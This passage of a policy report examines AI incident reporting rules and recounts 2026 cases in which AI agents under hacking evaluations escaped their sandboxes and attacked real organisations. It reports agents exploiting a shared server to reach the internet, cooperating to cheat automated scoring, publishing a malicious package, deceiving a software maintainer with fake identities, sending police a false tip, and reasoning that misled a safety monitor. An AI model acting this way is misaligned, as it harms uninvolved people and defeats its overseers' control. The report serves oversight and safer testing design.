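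|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked weapons request | Not reportable, because no harm followed | Not reportable | Could qualify as near harm, but the public would rarely hear of it |
| AI-assisted theft of $200,000 | Possibly reportable as serious harm to property | Not reportable | Qualifies if it becomes public |
| Jailbreak found by a tester | Not a serious incident | Not reportable | At most an "issue", the database's label for harm that has not yet occurred |

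The theft is the hardest case to classify in the EU. The Act sets no minimum loss, and lawyers could dispute whether stolen money counts as harm to property. They could also dispute whether the model led to the theft if the fraudster could easily have written the messages without it. But the question may never come up, because the developer and the victim may each see only part of the crime.

In California the theft falls far below the $1 billion threshold. Even a $2 billion theft might not count if a person directed the model throughout, because the clause on theft covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. It can be unclear whether oversight was meaningful, as in the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, where Claude did most of the work but people stepped in at key points. The campaign caused no known deaths or billion-dollar losses, so California would probably not have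 required a report regardless of how that question was answered.

The EU's regulator, the AI Office, could also learn about the jailbreak from an updated risk assessment. Under the code, developers give the office their assessment of a model's risks and must update it if something seriously undermines their reasons for calling those risks acceptable. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might well do that. But the update would not count as an incident report, and a developer could conclude that its other safeguards still made the risk acceptable.

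### Why most near misses fall outside

Only the last of California's four kinds of critical safety incident can apply before anyone is hurt, and it concerns a model that deceives its developer, which is misalignment rather than misuse. Neither state requires developers to report near misses involving misuse. For example, someone who stole a model's weights could remove the safeguards and use the model for anything, but California requires a report of the theft only if it results in death or injury.

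Lawmakers have good reason to leave out most near misses, because there are so many. Anthropic's latest classifier system refuses about one real request in 2,000. If a service with similar classifiers handled 100 million requests a day, it would refuse 50,000 a day, about the number of reports NASA's aviation system receives in five months. Many of those refusals would be false alarms. An agency that received them all would learn little and might miss the few that mattered.

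A law could select near misses by how many defences failed, as nuclear analysts do, and leave out requests that the first safeguard stopped. Sidhu and colleagues describe a disagreement among specialists over which events developers should report. Some want them to report every incident and near miss because small problems can add up to serious ones.

California may soon widen its definition, after an OpenAI test in July 2026 led to a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. A state official told a hearing in August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to propose changes, including reports on "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November and not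 yet law, would expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). An expansion limited to loss of control would still leave out the jailbreak and the blocked weapons request.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it lobbied against the bill in 2025. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who suspects that tougher rules would also hold back OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI may want both stronger oversight and an advantage over competitors, and legislators can judge the proposed rules without knowing which motive is stronger.

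Anthropic proposed its own federal law in June. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) largely copies California's definition but drops the condition that stolen weights must lead to death or injury. It also starts the 15-day deadline when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. These changes would cover one important kind of near miss but leave out most others. The Senate bill for a new cyber review board goes furthest on near misses of the proposals in Congress, because the board would collect anonymised reports of them.

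### Ortega's proposal for a national-security incident regime

Under Ortega's 2025 proposal, anything that weakened a developer's written "national security case" for its model, including a near miss, would count as an incident. Ortega divides the work after an incident into a rapid response and a longer effort to improve defences.

The developer would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. If harm was still possible, the agency would coordinate the response. Later it could investigate the cause, with access to the model, internal documents and the attacker's conversations. It could then order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Under the current state laws, by contrast, what one company learns from an incident may never lead to changes at another.

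Ortega illustrates the process with a hypothetical attack on an electricity grid. A developer that has claimed its safeguards resist jailbreaks discovers that someone used its model to write deceptive emails to grid employees. It alerts the agency six hours later, and the agency warns the grid operator and the police. About 20 days after the report, the agency starts to investigate and finds that a new jailbreak got past the classifier. It turns the jailbreak into a set of tests that all developers must run before release, and orders those that had ignored this kind of email attack to add it to their security cases.

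Of the three events above, the tester's jailbreak would almost certainly be reportable if the developer had claimed that its safeguards were robust. The blocked weapons request would not, because it supports that claim. The $200,000 theft would be reportable only if it revealed a weakness that also mattered for national security.

The proposal has several problems, some of which Ortega acknowledges:

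- Developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible, because every claim creates something to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
- Nobody has defined how much evidence "weakens" a claim. The 385 universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI's expert produced for Grok 4.5 could count as one incident or as 385.
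- A developer that doesn't look for misuse has nothing to report. Ortega leaves open how closely developers should have to monitor conversations.
- The agency would need staff who could investigate a frontier model, and Ortega does not examine whether a government could hire them.
- It is unclear who would report misuse of open-weight models.

Ortega supports each part of the plan with a precedent from aviation, nuclear power or biological research. US laboratories must report within 24 hours when certain engineered organisms escape containment, even if nobody falls ill. These precedents are good evidence that regulators can demand fast reports of near misses, but weaker support for Ortega's rule that each company's own claims decide what counts. Nuclear plants use a list of reportable events written by the NRC, such as the activation of emergency cooling. A similar list for AI could include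 a universal jailbreak for weapons questions, or a classifier that was switched off by mistake. It would be less flexible than Ortega's rule but harder for a company to narrow.

### Public databases and the news

There are three main public records of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept submissions from the public, and editors review them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the third, which collects incidents from news reports.

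*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used a copy of the AI Incident Database that contained 815 incidents. By March 2026, the database had 1,366. The total alone doesn't show whether this increase of about two thirds reflects more harm, more news coverage or more work by the editors. Editors have to decide by hand whether a new report describes an incident already in the database. Russo and colleagues built a tool that suggests likely matches, which could save time but would not help with events that nobody submits.

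Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined incident database entries up to May 2024. Four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents. Its most common sources were American and British news outlets, led by the *Guardian*. In the AIAAIC Repository, 47% of entries concerned the United States alone and 2.3% India. About 21% involved media, entertainment, sport or the arts, and 4.4% involved banking and financial services.

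Those last two percentages may reflect news coverage more than harm. Suppose that in one year criminals commit 1,000 AI-assisted bank frauds and make 20 fake videos of celebrities. If journalists report 1% of the frauds and 80% of the videos, a database built from the news will contain 10 frauds and 16 videos. The videos will look more common, although there were 50 times as many frauds. If journalists report 3% of frauds the next year because they have become more interested in them, the number in the database will triple even if criminals commit no more than before.

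This bias affects near misses most, because a blocked request or a transfer that a bank clerk stopped rarely makes the news. The databases are still valuable for finding examples and noticing new kinds of harm that developers do not mention, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common misuse is or judging whether a safeguard has reduced it.

### Confidential exchange

Companies share details privately when they are too sensitive to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement, including Amazon and Meta, which had joined later. The agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a developer's systems, and model capabilities that could endanger public safety. One company can therefore tell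 the others how an attack works without publishing a guide for attackers.

The arrangement is voluntary, and outsiders cannot see how often members use it or whether anyone fixes a weakness as a result. Developers outside the group may not receive the warnings, which is a serious gap when attackers can choose the weakest model. FAR.AI found the most jailbreaks in a model from a company that was not a member in March 2025.

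Government institutes can check whether a fix works. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models from several companies and publishes general results, which gives the public some information that the Forum's private exchanges do not. But the institutes depend largely on companies for access.

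A third channel serves potential victims. Banks have shared warnings about attacks through an industry group, FS-ISAC, since 1999, and American state and local governments have a similar group called MS-ISAC. In the bank fraud described earlier, the clerk's story would belong in FS-ISAC and the fraudster's conversations in the Frontier Model Forum, so each group would have half of the evidence. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI version of these groups, which could combine the evidence if banks and AI developers both took part.

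California is well placed to pass on warnings because its reporting portal belongs to a state cybersecurity centre that also offers public bodies free membership of MS-ISAC, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. SB 53 allows officials to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention rival developers. If a developer reported an incident in January 2027, just after the first annual summary, the state might not publish even an anonymised account of it for almost a year.

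### Reasons to stay silent

Liability is the most direct reason for a developer to keep quiet about an incident. A victim's lawyer could use a report that a safeguard failed as evidence that the developer was careless. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests, which reduces this risk, but a court can still order the company to hand over documents. American pilots get more protection for reporting, because a timely report can spare them a penalty for an accidental violation. SB 53 gives developers no similar protection, and Anthropic's proposal explicitly rejects legal immunity for companies that comply with a federal law. Immunity would probably bring in more reports, but it could leave victims without compensation.

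State penalties for failing to report an AI incident are small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million, but only if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a company thought the state had a 10% chance of finding out, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, which could easily be less than it would lose in legal fees and customers by reporting. New York's limit rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU's fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so they give the largest companies a much stronger incentive to report.

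ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance with SB 53 and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. This is a serious criticism, because the state is unlikely to discover an incident that only the developer can see. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, views SB 53 more favourably, as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy. It too says that California needs to make sure developers report enough information about serious incidents.

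Publicity creates a similar problem even without a lawsuit. A company that describes its failures can look more dangerous than a rival that has just as many but doesn't disclose them. Anonymised summaries protect honest companies from this comparison, but they prevent customers from using the reports to choose the safer product.

Trade secrets and privacy limit how much a company can share. Explaining how an attack got past a classifier may reveal how the classifier works. The most useful evidence is often the attacker's conversation, which may include personal information about victims or innocent people. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. Companies can reduce this risk by publishing a description of the attack method and sharing the full conversation only with investigators.

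Competition law is also a concern when rival companies share information. An exchange about a jailbreak is easy to defend, but discussing when to release a model or how much to charge for safer access could look like collusion. In 2015, Congress gave companies some antitrust and liability protection for sharing signs of cyberattacks. The law lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it for a limited period. Even while in force, it was better suited to sharing malicious internet addresses than to sharing evidence that a model could help build a biological weapon.

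### Outside testers and the OpenAI dismissals

Outside testers have fewer reasons to stay silent about a developer's weaknesses, but the developer could close their accounts or sue them, because its terms of use may forbid the attacks they need to try. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith and disclose weaknesses responsibly. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. That policy does not bind companies, and it may not cover someone who tests for harmful answers instead of ordinary security flaws.

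Formal evaluators are gaining a clearer role. California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed two bills, one creating a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and the other setting up a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic's proposal would let evaluators publish their concerns about a developer as long as they protected confidential information. Neither approach does much to help a student who finds a jailbreak at home and has no contract with the company.

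SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report dangers and lets them sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. The law now mainly protects employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed a problem might have to rely on older, more general laws.

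A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to draw the line between confidentiality and outside scrutiny. On 9 October, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

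The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A researcher can believe that an evaluator needs certain information while the company believes that its rules forbid sharing it. An outsider cannot judge who was right from the public statements, because they do not establish what the researchers shared, what the rules said or whether managers had approved similar exchanges before.

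The case points to a gap in the law, whichever side is right. SB 53 protects qualifying employees who report serious concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR. Developers and evaluators could prevent some disputes by agreeing in writing, before a test, which staff may talk to the evaluator, what they may share and who settles disagreements.

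### What makes a report useful

California's reporting form has to collect only four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. This is enough information to alert an official, but other developers can't learn anything from it. A developer may add information later but does not have to.

Sidhu and colleagues found that proposed reporting systems differ partly because their designers disagree about what reports are for. A quick warning should be short because the developer may know little in the first hours, while explaining the cause takes longer. The EU code handles this better than SB 53 because it requires both early reports and a final one. The form should also let the developer mark a date or number of victims as an estimate.

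In the bank fraud case, a first report might state only that a fraudster had used a chatbot to impersonate a bank's security staff, and that at least one customer had started a transfer. The final report should explain how the fraudster got around the model's refusal and why the classifier missed it. It should record that the clerk stopped the payment, so that readers don't credit the software. It should also estimate how much the chatbot added to what the fraudster could have done with a template from the internet.

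Other developers need enough detail from that report to test their own classifiers for the same weakness, banks need to know what made the clerk suspicious, and the public can learn the general method without the exact wording of the requests. Some months later, the developer should add to the report whether the new classifier stopped altered versions of the fraud and how many genuine warnings from banks it blocked by mistake.

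## When testing harms outsiders

Several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 began as safety tests. Between January and July, models being tested for hacking ability attacked real companies and people who had not agreed to take part. The attacks resulted from a combination of human mistakes and misalignment, during tests meant to find out what a misused model could do. They were not themselves misuse, because nobody running the tests intended harm.

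Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its hacking ability, because refusals would hide what the model could do for an attacker who got past them. Some testers also give the model internet access, since a human attacker would have it and the model may need to download tools. These choices make the results more realistic, but they also remove protections for everyone else online, so outsiders bear part of the risk.

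### The Hugging Face breach

The largest of these incidents hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never planned to release. Each copy of a model, or agent, worked on its own task in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents had no direct internet access but could fetch software from a shared internal server. They found previously unknown flaws in that server and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

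| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through the server during training | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff decided there was no need to stop the test |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server after taking control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed hacking tests |
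| 8 July | Reached the internet again by another route | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19–21 July | Set off another alert inside OpenAI | OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day |

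When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it knew that an AI system was responsible but not whose, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were involved. The agents had run their own code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live data-processing system, taken login details and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

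The evaluation organisation METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) had first said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

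Faulty tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating and for probing the systems around it.

The agents looked for a way out because their tasks were impossible, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI let them continue. Its staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the break-in. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it already knowing what to look for.

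### Anthropic's review and Irregular's faulty environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. All three took place in environments run by Irregular, a firm that builds tests for AI developers. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

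In the first incident, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems in four runs, took login details and reached a database of live records. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from it to get further into that company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

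Anthropic began notifying the three organisations on 27 July. By the end of the month it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500, which helps explain why nobody had found them. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of test records after the fact. If a reviewer had picked 1% of these runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been:

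1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06, or 6%

Even a 10% sample would have missed all six slightly more than half the time.

The full review also missed a set of runs, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR. These runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

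In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation. By September, after further investigation, Anthropic had concluded that Claude tended to misread evidence in ways that let it continue, and was willing to risk harm to complete its task. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it still took harmful actions until the evidence was unmistakable. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it kept attacking in most reruns from earlier points in the same test.

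On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the internet in one of Irregular's tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*. Irregular's faulty setup had therefore exposed outsiders to models from two competing companies.

### The UK institute's incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that the institute ran 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' hacking classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions that affected, or could have affected, real people and organisations.

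| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

About one in five Mythos 5 runs went wrong, but that rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and some later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

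In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, described by the software developer Willison (2026), another member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it on an isolated machine, and the agent briefly gained access to that machine.

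AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that the institute briefed the authorities and cut off all access to the models that day. The agents had already been active for up to three days when the team noticed. The team detected the problem through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the test itself.

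The test's design made trouble more likely. Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by leaving the intended task. AISI also says that it had not specifically told agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. Daily Sabah reports a different account from OpenAI, which says that both of its model's actions involved internet use that the instructions had forbidden. If OpenAI is right, clearer instructions alone would not have prevented those actions.

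Willison was not surprised that models attacked real targets when they had open internet access and no hacking classifiers. AISI accepts part of this criticism. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. But the test design doesn't fully explain this behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

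### How one disclosure led to others

OpenAI could compare Hugging Face's 16 July announcement with its own evidence four days later. OpenAI's disclosure then led Anthropic to carry out a review, which found intrusions that some of the victims had missed, including one more than six months old. AISI discovered its incident through its own alarm, then began to check its past tests for similar behaviour.

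The search later spread beyond hacking tests. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder while practising on random web pages. The police system marked it as spam. Claude sent the tip on 18 July, but Anthropic did not find it until 28 September. The police department called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Claude also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

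Hugging Face reported its break-in before anyone had named OpenAI, and GitHub, the website where AISI's agents tried to plant code, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules. This weighs against the suspicion of some commentators, reported by Out-Law, that the summer's disclosures were publicity stunts meant to show how powerful the models were, although companies can benefit from that impression.

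The events differed greatly in how much harm they did:

| Tests | Attempts that failed | Limited real effects | Confirmed damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym tests | Various other break-in attempts | Unauthorised use of four accounts on other services | Break-in at Hugging Face, with theft of login details, data and private code |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Attempts to find money to pay for a phone number | A malicious package ran on 15 systems, most with no known further harm | Break-ins in all four incidents, with theft of login details and user data, and some deleted records |
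| AISI's test | Planting malicious code and deceiving real people | Brief access to an outsider's isolated machine | None found |
| Anthropic's October cases | | A false police tip, incomplete visa applications and commands run on a university's server | None reported |

AISI's case was mostly a near miss. The institute says that in several instances the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer and the person who isolated the code deserve much of the credit, but neither had agreed to be part of AISI's defences.

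### What had changed by December 2026

All of the organisations promised changes. The table lists what they say they have done and what remained unfinished or lacked public confirmation.

| Organisation | Reported as done | Unfinished or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked ExploitGym, shut down the research model, restricted internet routes and expanded monitoring | Tools to stop tests across the whole company, and rules for which behaviour must trigger a response |
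| Anthropic | Added a monitor that blocks escape attempts, set rules for outside testers, and turned off live internet access in its internal tests | METR's investigation, and Anthropic's own analysis of the AISI incident |
| Irregular | Told OpenAI that it had fixed the faults and added safeguards | Any independent check of the repairs |
| AISI | Stopped the tests and isolated the machines | New network controls, live monitoring, a check of past tests and a review by METR |

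These are mostly the organisations' own accounts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that Anthropic tried its new blocking tools on the October cases and they stopped all of them. This is a useful check, but the tools still need testing on behaviour their designers have not seen.

The only published independent review of these incidents appears to be METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' work. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says it noted every removal that mattered to its conclusions.

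The review is good evidence of what the agents did, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI missed the warnings. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were outside the agreed scope. METR also admits to worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, although it stands by its findings. Aviation avoids this problem because the NTSB does not need an airline's invitation to investigate a crash.

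Anthropic signed an agreement in September that gives METR wider access, including to staff, for an initial eight weeks. METR published a report on Anthropic in November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the report covers AI use in research and is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. METR does not appear to have published the results of that investigation or of the AISI review.

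### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

In a test in October 2026, Cathedral, a startup that develops hacking and defence tools for the US government, used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through flaws in other companies' software. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents succeeded in less than 12 hours, after Cathedral's human researchers had tried for several days and failed.

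The agents accessed salary information, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which exposed contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. Cathedral did not access Anthropic's source code or model weights. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day.

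Unlike the companies hit during the summer, Anthropic had invited attacks of this kind through its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find and report security flaws under set rules. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and of breaking those rules by not disclosing the full extent of its activity. Cathedral says it followed research standards (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

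The public statements do not settle who is right. It would help to know when the agents first found private information and how much more they collected afterwards. Cathedral had to enter a system to prove the weakness was real, but reading many people's salaries would add little to that proof. The finding was valuable, because Anthropic could not have protected its business systems by strengthening Claude's safeguards. But the employees and customers whose information Cathedral reached had not joined the bug bounty programme, and Anthropic could not consent for everyone affected.

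### Conditions for an acceptable test

A tester needs consent from the owner of every system that the test is meant to reach. Testers can get this for a planned attack on one company, if the agreement also covers its suppliers' software and the handling of personal data. They cannot get it for a test that might spread across the whole internet. If testers cannot ask the people they might affect, they have to keep the model away from those people.

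Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. Under these rules, hacking tests should normally have no internet access, and the tester should verify this before each test. The tester should also have the model try to escape the test environment beforehand, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second isolated environment. Shared internal services need checking too, because OpenAI's agents escaped through a server that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

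Isolation makes a test less realistic, so it may underestimate what an attacker could do online. Testers can use copies of real websites, but they also need to block the originals. One of Anthropic's models submitted a real government form when the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. AISI still plans to allow internet access where a test needs it, but with tighter limits and a specific justification each time. This compromise is reasonable if the controls work, because a developer that never tests a model's hacking ability may release a model far more dangerous than it realises.

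The task must also have a legitimate solution. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm this, and to give limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") rather than as statements that may be false ("you have no internet access"). The model also needs a way to give up. In the January incident, Claude broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

A person or program has to watch the test while it runs. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, the technical chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that detection after the fact "will not be enough". A monitor should check network activity as well as the model's reasoning. Anthropic tried an after-the-fact monitor on the records of the Mythos 5 case, but the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated and raised no alarm.

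Supervision only helps if an alarm leads to action, so the tester should write a stopping rule in advance. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This would help with confusing alerts, but on 27 June staff had traced the activity to the test and still let it continue. A better rule would also list behaviour that always ends a test, such as reaching an unapproved system, even when staff understand why it happened.

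Finally, the tester should have to notify anyone the test affects as soon as it can identify them, without waiting for a full explanation. Victims need to know quickly which login details to change and what to look for. Hugging Face had to investigate for days without knowing where the attack came from. Anthropic's rules for testers set no deadline for telling outsiders, and a California official said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. On 9 October, the Trump administration told AI companies to notify the people and organisations affected by such incidents and fix the problems. A fixed deadline would make that easier to enforce, but it would have to run from when the tester could reasonably have discovered the harm. Otherwise, a company that rarely checks its records could take months to tell a victim and still meet the deadline.

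## How misuse attempts and published findings can help attackers

A red team can keep a test fully isolated and still cause harm later, when it publishes what it found. Real misuse attempts can also do lasting damage even when defenders stop them. There are four main routes to harm:

- An attempt injures people even though it fails in its main aim.
- Attackers learn from an attempt, whether or not it succeeds.
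- Publicity gives other people the idea.
- Attackers reuse a finding or tool that someone made for defence.

Investigators can often document injuries and reused tools, but they rarely have good evidence of what inspired an attacker.

### Evidence for the four routes

Russian-speaking criminals failed to gain access to an unreleased Claude model but still harmed others, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report. They used access keys stolen from an AI vendor to run further attacks, so the keys' owner paid for the computing and the attacks appeared to come from its account. The group had earlier taken about 26 gigabytes of data from another victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. A developer that recorded only the failed attempt on its model would overlook these victims. The case is good evidence that failed attempts can harm people, but it doesn't show how often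 they do.

Once the same group found an approach that worked, it reused that approach on one AI company after another with small changes. Attackers can also learn from refusals. When Claude refused to help a Russian influence operation name real people as militants, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Such cases probably make learning from failure look more common than it is, because attackers who give up leave little for investigators to find.

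Evidence of imitation is weaker and mostly historical. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, wrote in a 1999 memo that it had noticed these weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, but al-Qaeda already wanted to kill large numbers of people, so the warnings may have affected its choice of weapon more than its intentions.

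Timing alone is less convincing evidence that one attack inspired another. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, a fugitive named Clayton Waagner mailed hundreds of hoax anthrax letters to abortion clinics. The real letters may have encouraged him, but clinics had been receiving similar hoaxes since 1998.

There is more direct evidence that attackers reuse defensive work. Several operations in Anthropic's report used publicly available software that automates attacks, or modified versions of it. Security testers can use the same kind of software to check systems with the owner's permission. Anthropic also describes a suspected member of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to leak it. This person appeared to search bug bounty submissions for information about chosen targets, and claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000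 from two of the companies they extorted. It is unclear whether any submission led to a break-in.

### Why the spread of a method does not prove that publication caused it

In November 2025, Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002, the group that had Claude carry out most of an espionage campaign. By September 2026, Anthropic wrote that this operating model had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", from state services to people working alone. Some of them may have copied the published account, but the order of events doesn't prove that they did.

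AI models improved for everyone during those months, so different groups could have arrived at the same method independently, and several did build their own attack software. Anthropic's investigators had also learned to recognise the pattern, and the company chose its most notable cases for the report. The method might therefore have seemed to spread quickly even if nobody had read the 2025 account.

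The evidence would be better if attackers mentioned the account in their conversations with Claude or copied an unusual detail from it. The link is clearer for the public attack software because the attackers ran the published program itself. Even then, publishing it added only the harm that they could not have caused otherwise, and some of them could probably have written similar software with an AI model's help.

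### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this problem its usual vocabulary. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, sorts the risks of spreading true information into categories, several of which apply to misuse:

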